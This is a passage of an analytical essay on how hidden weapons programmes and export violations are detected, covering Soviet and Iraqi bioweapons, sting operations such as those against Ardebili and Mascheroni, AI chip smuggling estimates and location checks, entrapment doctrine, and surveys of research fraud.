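and the secret should have had an even chance of coming out within 2.6 years. Even odds over the whole period would require a leak rate of about 0.7 in a million, less than a fifth of Grimes's lowest.

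The model might still hold if it accounts for the compartments, which limited who knew the work's purpose. If the proportion cleared to know it was the same everywhere as at Vector, only about 460 people knew officially. The chance that they would leak in that time would have been 3% at Grimes's lowest rate and 81% at his FBI-laboratory rate. But many more people had worked out the purpose for themselves, so the right number is between 460 and 65,000.

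Fear and closed borders better explain why so few insiders are known to have defected earlier. Smithson describes scientists under constant surveillance in closed cities that did not appear on maps. They had no free newspaper to approach, and only a handful of trusted colleagues could travel abroad. Many objected to the work but thought that leaving would bring extreme consequences. After controls loosened, at least three insiders defected between October 1989 and the end of 1992, including another person from Pasechnik's institute. That is about 15 defections per million workers a year, a rate that would have produced 14 or 15 defections over the earlier period. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate, and some earlier defectors may remain secret. But the workforce had not grown, so its size can't explain the increase in known defections.

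The model also treats exposure as a single event, but Sverdlovsk was exposed in stages. Information from doctors and émigrés reached the West within a year, and analysts largely believed it, but a witness whom Moscow could not simply contradict did not arrive for another decade.

### Iraq and the growth medium

Iraq's programme was much smaller. It restarted in 1983 and, by Smithson's estimate, employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents just before the 1991 Gulf War, then secretly destroyed them and denied that they had existed. In the summer of 1991, the staff had to sign a statement accepting execution if they revealed anything. Over the 12 years until Iraq's admission in 1995, a group of 500 would have had a 2% chance of leaking at Grimes's lowest rate and a 77% chance at his FBI rate, so their silence is consistent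 with the model.

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had the job of disarming Iraq after the war, found a way in through purchases. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria, supposedly for its Health Ministry. Hospitals in Iraq used only 200 kg a year, according to *FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule*. The imports would have lasted them

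39,000 kg / 200 kg ≈ 195 years

Growth medium is an everyday product, so a small order would have proved nothing. The evidence was that Iraq had ordered more than it could lawfully need, which inspectors could calculate because Iraq bought the medium abroad and had little civilian demand for it. A similar purchase would probably have gone unnoticed in the Soviet Union, which had a large biotechnology industry and supplied its programme mainly from domestic sources. Inspectors could also present the purchase records without endangering a spy.

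Even so, the inspectors needed four years, in a defeated country that had little power to refuse them. Administrative records led Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but it still denied making weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the programme, fled to Jordan, which hastened Iraq's admission that it had made weapons as well.

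The method might not have worked a second time, because Iraq learned to make its own growth medium after trouble with imports in 1990. The inspectors also had no good way to establish that the programme was over. They destroyed the main production plant in 1996, and Smithson thinks their work effectively ended the programme. But Davis reported in 1999 that UNSCOM had no confidence that Iraq had given it up.

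### Work outside governments

He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, edited the genes of human embryos and used them to start pregnancies, and twin girls were born in 2018. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, broke the story that November after finding the trial in a public Chinese registry. He Jiankui had registered it himself and was preparing to announce it. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

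The administrative record led to the exposure of He Jiankui's work only because a reporter read it, and no covert monitoring was involved. Several American scientists had known of He's plans or of a pregnancy, but none raised a public alarm. The case is weak evidence that secret research gets exposed, because He wanted credit for the result. A scientist who expected to profit without publishing would have had no reason to register anything. Exposure also came too late to prevent the births, though it may have deterred others.

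In December 2022 a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with mice, test kits and stored biological samples. Think Global Health's *Biosecurity's Blind Spot* calls the discovery accidental. That is mostly fair, since she was not looking for pathogens and no biosafety authority had sent her. But it was her job to look for building violations, so the discovery also depended on routine code enforcement.

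Few laws applied to what she found. The office of Rep. Jim Costa, who represents part of the region, says the city and county had to dispose of the contents under a decades-old city ordinance, at a cost of $350,000. Federal prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, over medical test kits, and a jury convicted him on all 12 counts in May 2026. Mid Valley Times' *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud* (2026) describes the counts as fraud, so the verdict doesn't establish that any research at Reedley was illegal.

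Police found a second site while Zhu was in custody. On 31 January 2026 they searched a house in Las Vegas that he owned, according to the local sheriff, and found refrigerators containing vials of unknown liquids. Newsday reported that the police were acting on a tip, which Zhou (2026), in the Epoch Times piece *Infographic*, says came from a house cleaner. Zhu's lawyer denied that his client was involved in any laboratory there, according to TribLive's *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found at Las Vegas*. The garage held more than 1,200 samples, but most had decayed too far for laboratories to identify.

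Think Global Health says that Zhu's arrest led investigators to the house, but he was arrested in October 2023, more than two years before the search. If the samples were there all that time, nobody checked the property records of a known suspect, which would have been far easier than searching a population for unknown suspects. Whatever the samples turn out to be, someone with ordinary access to the building noticed them before any authority did.

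### How a breach would come to light now

American rules still depend heavily on laboratories identifying themselves. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects laboratories that register listed organisms. Most other controls on dangerous pathogen research are conditions of federal funding, so a private laboratory that takes no grants and declares no listed organism has little reason to expect a federal biosafety inspector. For this reason, *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) calls for better oversight of biological research. A bill written in response to Reedley was still waiting for a hearing in February 2026, according to Rep. Jim Costa's office (2026).

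An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous *gain-of-function* research, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until officials wrote a stricter policy. The order directed officials to make institutions report such work, and violators could lose funding for up to five years. It also called for a strategy to cover research done without federal money. The reporting duty will catch careless institutions more readily than dishonest ones. The order may do more by making compliance a condition of payment. An insider who knows of a false certification might then be able to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which would raise r in the leak model.

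A breach of the Biological Weapons Convention would probably still come to light through a defector, an accident or a national intelligence service. The convention still has no inspectorate, and a government can falsify its voluntary declarations, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s when it described its programme as purely defensive. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where Russia and four other states hold a veto.

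Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In December 2022 the convention's members created a working group to consider verification among other measures. Smithson notes that many governments think verification is impossible and offers UNSCOM as a counterexample. UNSCOM shows that inspectors can uncover a hidden programme, but it had import records, years in Iraq and a defeated government to deal with. Inspectors working under a treaty would probably have less access. The visits to Russia ended when Russia began to bargain over the rules.

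## Undercover operations against suppliers and scientists

Iraq bought its growth medium from foreign companies that had no part in the weapons programme. A secret programme that buys or sells abroad has to tell strangers something about what it wants. Sting operations depend on this exposure, since any of those strangers may report the programme or already work for the enforcer.

### How a sting works

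The American case against Amir Hossein Ardebili went through all the usual stages: a lead, a cover identity, an offer, recorded proof of intent and an arrest. Ardebili was an engineer in Iran who bought military parts solely for the Iranian government. He sent American companies thousands of requests for quotes, and tips from companies in the trade gave investigators their lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian arms trafficker sentenced to 5 years*.

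Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement then set up dummy companies in Philadelphia, Boston and a European country that offered the kinds of parts Ardebili was looking for. He contacted them in 2004, and the two sides negotiated by e-mail and telephone for three years. By the autumn of 2007 he had agreed to buy radar components, aircraft sensors and a computer for F-4 fighter jets.

Proving Ardebili's intent was harder than getting an order from him. The Wisconsin Project's *Iranian Government Procurement Agent Sent Military Electronics to Iran* notes that one of the sensors he wanted is also used in commercial aircraft, so asking for it did not show that he knew he was breaking the law. In May 2006, an agent posing as a European supplier therefore wrote to him that the business was "ILLEGAL in US". Ardebili answered that he had been in it for a long time. In a hotel room in Tbilisi,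 Georgia, agents later filmed him telling them that Iran's government expected a war with the United States.

They had chosen Georgia because it was close to Iran and likely to extradite him. Officers arrested him there on 2 October 2007, and he pleaded guilty in an American court the following May. He faced up to 140 years in prison, according to The Jerusalem Post. Prosecutors asked for 12 to 14 years, and in December 2009 the judge sentenced him to five.

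The government kept the case secret for about two years after the arrest while investigators followed up leads. This may have helped them catch other people but deterred nobody in the meantime. Losing Ardebili may not have hurt Iran much either. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Iran encouraged a "cottage industry" of competing brokers, so others could take over his business.

### Strangers and solitary work

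The number of strangers a violator has to deal with largely decides whether a sting can reach him. Suppose that a share q of the people he might approach are agents or would report him, and that he approaches k of them, chosen independently. The chance that at least one of them exposes him is

d = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

In the earlier example of a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, deterrence required d = 0.1. If the violator needs only one stranger, a tenth of all strangers would have to be unsafe. If he needs five, only about 2% would have to be unsafe. Someone like Ardebili, who writes to a thousand companies, has a 63% chance of exposure even if only one in a thousand would report him.

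Sellers are exposed in the same way. *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI's study of AI chip smuggling, points out that dealers in smuggled chips are partly visible because they have to find customers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. An undercover agent could presumably have done the same.

If k is zero, d is zero too, however many agents there are. A theorist or programmer who already has the knowledge and equipment he needs doesn't have to answer anyone's offer. An agent could still try to befriend him, but would first have to find him and then explain an interest in work he had told nobody about. Laboratory scientists are easier to reach because they buy organisms, DNA and equipment. Any scientist who wants money, a customer or a collaborator is also easier to reach, and proposals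 for stings on AI researchers rely on such wants. A small software project could also finish well before a three-year operation like the one against Ardebili.

### An informant in the Khan network

A fake supplier is less useful against people who trade mainly with old acquaintances. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Several of his suppliers, including the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner, had worked with him since the 1970s. Tinner's sons Urs and Marco joined the business later. According to a 2004 Malaysian police report, the network sent Urs in 2002 to a factory in Malaysia that was making centrifuge parts for Libya.

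Urs Tinner was also an informant for the CIA. He said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the agency about a shipment to Libya. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted the ship carrying it, the BBC China, to the Italian port of Taranto, where searchers found five containers of centrifuge parts. They missed another container, which reached Libya. Libya later reported it.

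In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The seizure probably hastened the decision but can't be the whole explanation, because Libyan officials had already begun secret talks with Britain in March. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him almost at once.

An informant inside the business could tell the CIA about suppliers and customers whom agents running a fake shop would never have met. But to keep learning from such sources, governments had to let the network go on trading. An official British review of intelligence, chaired by Lord Butler, reported in 2004 that the agencies had delayed closing the network to find out how far it extended. By the time they acted, Libya had received centrifuges and a weapon design.

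The operation also produced poor evidence for a court. Like the CIA's source in Taiwan, Urs Tinner was far more useful for stopping a programme than for convicting anyone. The Swiss government had files from the Tinner case destroyed in 2007, saying they contained weapon designs, and refused to let prosecutors pursue the family's work for the CIA. The three Tinners pleaded guilty to export offences in 2012 under a shortened procedure, and none of them had to return to prison. No court examined in public what Urs Tinner had told the CIA, so his part in the seizure is known mainly from his own account and journalists.

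### The physicist who wanted a customer

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1979 until it laid him off in 1988. He kept promoting his own approach to nuclear fusion and quarrelled repeatedly with security officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Los Alamos Physicist Charged with Selling Nuke Info* summarises the indictment's account of his motives, according to which he tried and failed in 2007 to get a congressional hearing on the management of the country's nuclear weapons, and said the government would become his enemy if he did not get one.

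FBI agents played the customer by posing as Venezuelan officials. In recordings reported by WPSU's *U.S. Nuclear Scientist Caught In FBI Sting Is Jailed For Espionage* (2015), Mascheroni told them he could design and supervise the construction of 40 nuclear weapons for Venezuela, including one aimed at New York. He later admitted selling classified information in November 2008 and July 2009, and lying to the FBI in an October 2009 interview.

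The plea agreements allowed a sentence of 24 to 66 months for him and 12 to 24 months for his wife, Marjorie, who had edited technical documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*. He received 60 months and she a year and a day, according to the department's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015).

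Neither announcement explains what first drew the FBI to Mascheroni, although security officials had known him for years. The department stressed that the indictment did not accuse Venezuela of seeking or receiving any secrets. The sting therefore showed that he would sell to a government that approached him, but it could not show that he would have found a real buyer, or that he could have delivered 40 weapons to a country that would still have needed the uranium or plutonium.

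### Who reported Professor Roth

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for sharing controlled research with his students. In 2005 the US Air Force gave a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a contract to develop devices that use ionised gas to steer air over a drone's wings. Roth owned a minority stake in the company, and his former student Daniel Sherman helped run it. Roth's laboratory did part of the work under a subcontract that restricted access by foreigners.

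Roth nevertheless put a Chinese doctoral student, Xin Dai, on the project. Sherman objected, so they agreed to keep the controlled data away from Dai, but the separation soon broke down. Nobody outside the project intervened for about a year. The FBI had a chance to notice in 2005, when agents visited Roth to ask what another student, Sirous Nourgostar, would have access to in the laboratory. They were interested in Nourgostar because he was coming from Iran, according to The Daily Beast's *Air Force Scientist Spilled No Secrets. He Still Went to Prison*.

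Roth set off the investigation himself. In the spring of 2006 he wanted Nourgostar to replace Dai, who was about to graduate, but Sherman refused. Roth took the dispute to a university administrator, who thought the work might be controlled and sent him to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export-control officer. According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal judgment, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), Witherspoon concluded that the data were controlled and warned Roth not to take any of them on an upcoming lecture tour in China.

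He took some anyway. *Why the Professor Went to Prison* (Golden, 2012) reports that while he was on his way, the university told the FBI, the customs service and the State Department about its concerns. According to the Daily Beast, the export-control officer made the call. The university raised the alarm because a colleague's objection and Roth's own complaint had brought the project to the one official whose job was to recognise the problem.

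The FBI later tried a covert method, fitting Dai with a recorder and sending him to talk to Roth about testifying before a grand jury. Roth told him to tell the truth, and the recording was no use to the prosecution.

The documents were much more useful. Prosecutor Will Mackie's slides, *Export Control Laws, Technical Data and Academic Research Projects*, show the kinds of evidence he used, including signed contracts, weekly reports and a 2004 note in which Roth wrote that the project would use "6.2 money". In Pentagon budgeting, category 6.2 means applied research, and Roth knew that such funding usually brought export controls. Military contracts produce records like these, but privately funded work with no contract and no export-control office might have left nothing comparable.

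Roth argued that the data weren't controlled, because at that stage the plan was to test the devices on a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding that the controls covered every stage of a project whose final aim was a military drone. It also held that the government had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the official list of controlled arms. Roth received a four-year sentence, and Sherman, who testified against him, received 14 months. The university, which had reported the violation, faced no charges.

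Roth fell under the State Department's rules for military technology, which are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules on deemed exports. Brzezinski and Brackett (2011), in *Foreign Bribery and Illegal Exports*, explain that the State Department goes by a foreigner's most restricted citizenship, not the most recent one.

As of 2012, Roth was the only university professor or administrator ever prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act, passed 36 years earlier. That could mean academics rarely broke the law, or that hardly anyone noticed when they did. Golden adds that prosecutions would be rare in either case because the government relies on universities to disclose violations and usually lets them off with a warning when they do.

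The conviction made other universities more careful, and representatives of more than 75 attended official briefings on it. But caution can also shut out applicants. The head of an aerodynamics centre at the University of Notre Dame told Golden that he turned down applicants from the Middle East because getting approval for them, or keeping them on unrestricted work, was too difficult.

### Trackers and AI chips

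Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. These chips are a choke point for AI research, and buyers must get them from someone, so many of the methods that worked against Ardebili can also be used against smugglers. In the best-documented recent cases, however, investigators seem to have relied more on records and physical surveillance than on fake suppliers.

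In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the practice, that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Agents put the trackers in packaging and sometimes inside servers made by Dell and Super Micro, according to Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that they tracked only shipments already under investigation, to build cases against smugglers, and that American law enforcement had used the tactic on other goods for decades.

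Tracking a shipment differs from a sting because agents make no offer. A tracker shows where a server went but not who knew it would go there. Agents also need a lead, because they have to choose the shipment before it leaves. The report alerted smugglers to the method, which may deter some of them and make others harder to follow.

Several prosecutions followed or were already under way. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company. Export records showed that they had organised at least 21 shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. In November prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals (named in Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*). The indictment alleges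 that they used false paperwork and fake contracts, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

Operation Gatekeeper became public in December. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Officials had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and charged two more men. The announcement cites false shipping papers, more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, and conversations about how to get a detained shipment released. It doesn't mention undercover agents or what started the investigation.

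On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, as Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported. Prosecutors could still charge people for earlier shipments, but a rule that officials seem ready to drop probably deters less, because smugglers may doubt that the penalty will last.

The largest case came in 2026, when prosecutors accused Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through another company. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to that company long before the indictment. Also in 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send chips to China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). The Department of Justice brought that case in the Northern District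 of Georgia with help from the Pentagon's criminal investigators.

Outsiders can also find restricted chips in public records. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes. Some of these chips may not have been delivered, since one of the examples is a tender that had not yet been awarded. Even so, the buyers had described their orders in official documents that anyone with access could read. The count is tiny beside Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, so most buyers evidently leave no such record or leave it elsewhere.

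| Case | Undercover agents or informants | Tips and records |
|---|---|---|
| Khan network | A CIA informant in the Tinner family | Seized centrifuge parts |
| Ardebili | Agents posing as suppliers | Tips from American companies |
| Mascheroni | FBI agents posing as Venezuelan officials | Official announcements don't give the original lead |
| Roth | A student with a recorder, without result | The university's report, then contracts, e-mails and files |
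| Operation Gatekeeper | None in the official announcement | Shipping papers, bank transfers, a detained shipment |
| Super Micro | None in Epoch AI's account | An official hold on shipments before the indictment |

### Checking where a chip is

Trackers follow a few suspect shipments, while a *location check* would cover every controlled chip. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most

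0.010 s × 300,000 km/s / 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. Real networks are slower, which makes the estimate less precise, but a quick reply to a server in Singapore would still rule out Beijing.

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was preparing a bill to require location checks on chips after their sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act that month. As introduced, the act would require the Commerce Department to mandate location checks on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law.

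A month later *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the department could, without a new law, make periodic proof of location a condition of export licences. The checks would show which chips had disappeared and which exporter had sold them.

This would be open monitoring, because buyers would know about it. Unlike hidden trackers, it would give investigators leads, but it would also raise false alarms. If a million chips were abroad and 1% failed to reply because they were switched off or the network was down, investigators would have 10,000 innocent cases to sort out. Location checks may also put off lawful customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip that the company sold legally in China, and mentioned the American proposals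 for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such function.

### Entrapment

Critics of stings object that the government may create the crime it then punishes. Mascheroni, for example, might have done nothing worse in retirement than write angry letters to Congress if the FBI had not approached him. American federal courts address this objection mainly by examining the defendant's state of mind. If there is evidence that agents induced the crime, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit it before the agents approached him.

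The Supreme Court applied this test in *Jacobson v. United States* in 1992. Government agents posing as invented organisations wrote to a Nebraska farmer for more than two years before he ordered illegal pornography from them. The court threw out his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he was willing before the letters began. But merely offering someone an opportunity to commit a crime is not entrapment, and agents may lie about who they are.

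Ardebili would have had a weak defence under this test, because he was already asking real companies for military parts and he contacted the agents' companies himself. The agent's warning that the deal was illegal gave him a chance to withdraw, and his answer showed that he knew the deal was unlawful, which the courts require in arms-export cases. Mascheroni's case was less clear, but his wife admitted to a conspiracy that began in October 2007, and according to the government's charges, his conversations with the supposed Venezuelan official began in March 2008. If both dates are right, the couple had a plan before the FBI made its offer. Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided the question.

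Some American states instead use an objective test of whether the police behaved in a way that would tempt a normally law-abiding person. English courts take a similar approach. Under a 2001 House of Lords decision, a judge should stop a prosecution if the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime. An objective test limits what agents may do even to people who are willing to offend.

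A narrower American doctrine would matter a good deal for scientists. In *United States v. Hollingsworth* (1994), a federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the convictions of two men who had agreed to launder money for an undercover agent. They were willing, but they had no criminal contacts, and the court doubted that they could have become money launderers without the government's help. A defence lawyer could make the same argument for a physicist who has weapons knowledge but no foreign buyer. The prosecution could answer that a buyer isn't hard to find, since Vladimir Pasechnik reached a foreign government simply by visiting an embassy. Other appeals courts have declined to require proof that the defendant was in a position to commit the crime alone.

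A sting can also fail because the offer is too vague. Brzezinski and Brackett noted in 2011 that the Justice Department had begun using undercover agents against companies that bribed foreign officials. In the best-known of these stings, the FBI arrested 22 people from the military and police equipment trade after agents posed as representatives of Gabon's defence minister. The defence argued that the agents had never made it clear that the payment was a bribe. No jury convicted anyone, and the department dropped the case in 2012. A plain statement that the deal is illegal, like the one sent to Ardebili, makes conviction easier but may frighten off a cautious target.

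These tests determine whether it is fair to punish a particular person. They don't show whether a sting prevents harm, since a willing defendant might never have met a real buyer. They also do little to restrain an intelligence service that wants to stop a shipment and doesn't plan to prosecute anyone.

### Who gets caught

Stings are most likely to catch people who answer strangers, and the most dangerous violators may not respond to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 violators are careless and 80 are careful, and that stings catch half of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. The average detection probability is then 11.6%, which is enough to deter a violator in the example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9. But careful violators face only a 2% chance of being caught, so the penalty would have to be 49 times the gain to deter them.

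Ardebili fits this pattern. He advertised his needs to thousands of companies and had never left Iran before his trip to Tbilisi, on which he brought his father. An official on the case said he was no hardened criminal. But a second operation in 2009 shows that experience doesn't always protect a dealer who still needs new business. It caught Jacques Monsieur, a Belgian arms dealer and former spy who, according to American authorities, had supplied Iran for years. The Los Angeles Times reports that agents met him in luxury hotels in Paris and London to negotiate over fighter-jet engines.

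Arresting a dealer can also expose people who were more careful. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals, including successful ones. Enforcers can then pursue a careless broker's suppliers and customers, as American investigators tried to do while they kept Ardebili's arrest secret. These investigations take staff and money. CNAS calculated that three reported chip-smuggling cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than twice the Commerce Department's annual export enforcement budget of about $55 million.

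### Fear of stings in a market

Supporters of stings argue that stings also deter people whom no agent approaches. A buyer in an illegal market can't sue a dishonest seller or openly check his references, so he has to rely on trust. A few well-publicised arrests could make him suspect every stranger, and so prevent far more deals than agents could take part in themselves.

The economist George Akerlof described a similar process in his 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars leave the market. In a sting, the buyer can't tell a real smuggler from an undercover agent, so he may demand a discount for the risk, or insist on introductions and small trial orders that slow the trade.

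Dutch police tried to create this sort of distrust in 2017. They secretly took control of Hansa, an online drug market, ran it for about a month and then announced what they had done. Some dealers changed their names and security measures, but many moved to other markets and online drug sales continued. The drug trade has many sellers and steady demand, so a similar operation might have a larger effect on a small trade in nuclear or biological equipment. It might also leave the enforcer worse off if the few remaining dealers work only with old friends, as Khan largely did.

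Undercover operations can also harm lawful trade. Many controlled goods are dual-use, and a supplier who fears that any new customer might be a smuggler or an undercover agent may turn away small companies and foreign laboratories with legitimate needs.

How much sellers distrust strangers also depends on where agents can arrest them. CNAS found 132 listings for export-controlled AI chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, many with photographs. Selling these chips is legal in China, so a dealer there can advertise to strangers with little fear of American agents as long as he stays in the country. Ardebili was similarly safe until he agreed to meet in Georgia.

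## Surveys and statistics on undetected violations, whistleblowing and surveillance

Outsiders have an unusual chance to estimate how much AI chip smuggling American enforcers miss, because dealers in China can sell restricted chips openly. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI collected indictments and press reports covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers had allegedly diverted by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the real total is 660,000, about a third of the AI computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

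### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI estimated smuggling at each of these two points and combined the estimates.

On the supply side, the known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, make up 89% of that. The evidence on Megaspeed comes from journalists rather than an indictment. They found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't show where the missing processors went, a problem nuclear inspectors also face when they compare records with stocks. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing processors reached China.

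The known cases then need two corrections, one for false or exaggerated allegations and one for smuggling that nobody noticed. A rough version of the calculation takes the midpoint of the range for each of the two big cases (106,000 and 56,000), adds 30,000 for all the others, assumes that 80% of what people alleged is accurate, and assumes that a quarter of all smuggling comes to light:

(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

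Epoch AI ran a simulation that draws each of these inputs from a range, and its median for the supply end was about 530,000. The quarter is the input that matters. If 80% of smuggling comes to light, the same formula gives 190,000, and if only 10% does, it gives 1.5 million. Those figures almost reproduce the study's own range for the supply end, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the assumed detection rate. (A footnote in the study puts the top of the assumed range at 60%, not 80%.)

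Nobody measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales reached a similar figure for corporate fraud by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. All its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to scrutinize the old accounts. The economists compared how much fraud came to light at those companies and at others, and inferred that only about a third is normally detected. Chip smuggling has had no such forced inspection. Epoch AI's study is good evidence that a lot of smuggling happens, but it can't show that enforcers find a quarter of it, because that figure was an assumption.

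At the dealers' end, the calculation multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who do without a dealer. For 2024, the middle of the assumed ranges is about 75 dealers selling 1,560 chips each, with 82% of chips passing through dealers:

75 × 1,560 / 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

That is close to the median of 140,000 for the same year in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), but the match means little because Epoch AI took most of these ranges from CNAS. The estimate from the dealers' end had a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period. The estimates from the two ends roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but several cases appear in both lists and much of the evidence comes from the same newspaper investigations.

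If every allegation is true, the documented share of the smuggling is

282,000 / 660,000 ≈ 43%

at the median estimate and

282,000 / 1,600,000 ≈ 18%

at the top of the range. With the rounded figure of 300,000, the shares are 45% and 19%. At the bottom of the range, nearly all smuggling has already come to light.

Epoch AI's list of documented smuggling leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, so it consists mostly of chips that nobody stopped. One $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, and the study still counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled. An indictment a year later may punish the seller, but the buyer has had the use of the chips in the meantime. Because the estimate doesn't include the number of shipments that customs officers blocked, nobody can use it to calculate an interception rate.

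In the earlier example, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, a detection probability of 43%, or even 18%, would be more than enough to deter. Yet Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. This is probably partly because the 43% is a share of chips, not of smugglers. Two cases make up most of the documented total, so someone who ships a few dozen chips at a time may run a far smaller risk. Many of those involved are also in China, where American prosecutors can't reach them. And the reward for smuggling grew in April 2025, when the United States restricted another popular chip.

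### Research fraud

Making up data is a useful comparison for restricted research because a scientist can do it alone at a desk, with no suppliers or accomplices. Researchers have also measured it by asking scientists whether they have done it.

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled surveys of scientists about their own conduct. About 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data or results at least once (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 4.5%). In surveys about colleagues, 14% of respondents knew of someone who had done so. The second figure is harder to use because several respondents may have the same colleague in mind.

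Admission rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In mailed surveys that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the share of scientists admitting to either fell to 0.6%. Fanelli also cites a survey of research trainees in San Diego in which 4.9% said they had modified results in the past, but 81% said they would be willing to select, omit or fabricate data to win a grant or publish a paper. He concludes that self-reports understate the problem, which seems right, since few people would admit to fraud they hadn't committed.

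A later Dutch survey tried to make confession safer. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used a *randomised response* method, in which chance decides some of the answers, so that a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. In a simple version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, ticks "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 54% of all respondents tick "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin, and the true rate is

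(0.54 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 8%

By this kind of method, an estimated 8.3% of the 6,813 respondents had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years (confidence interval 6.2% to 10.3%).

That is about four times the pooled figure from the older surveys, for a much shorter period. Better protection for respondents may explain some of the difference. But at the institutions where the researchers could calculate a response rate, only 21% of those invited took part, and they may not have been typical. The method can also produce false confessions. In the coin version, if 2% of honest respondents misread the instructions and tick "yes" after a tail, the estimate rises by about two points. Fanelli describes an earlier survey of economists that used randomised response for part of its sample and got no more admissions that way than from direct questions.

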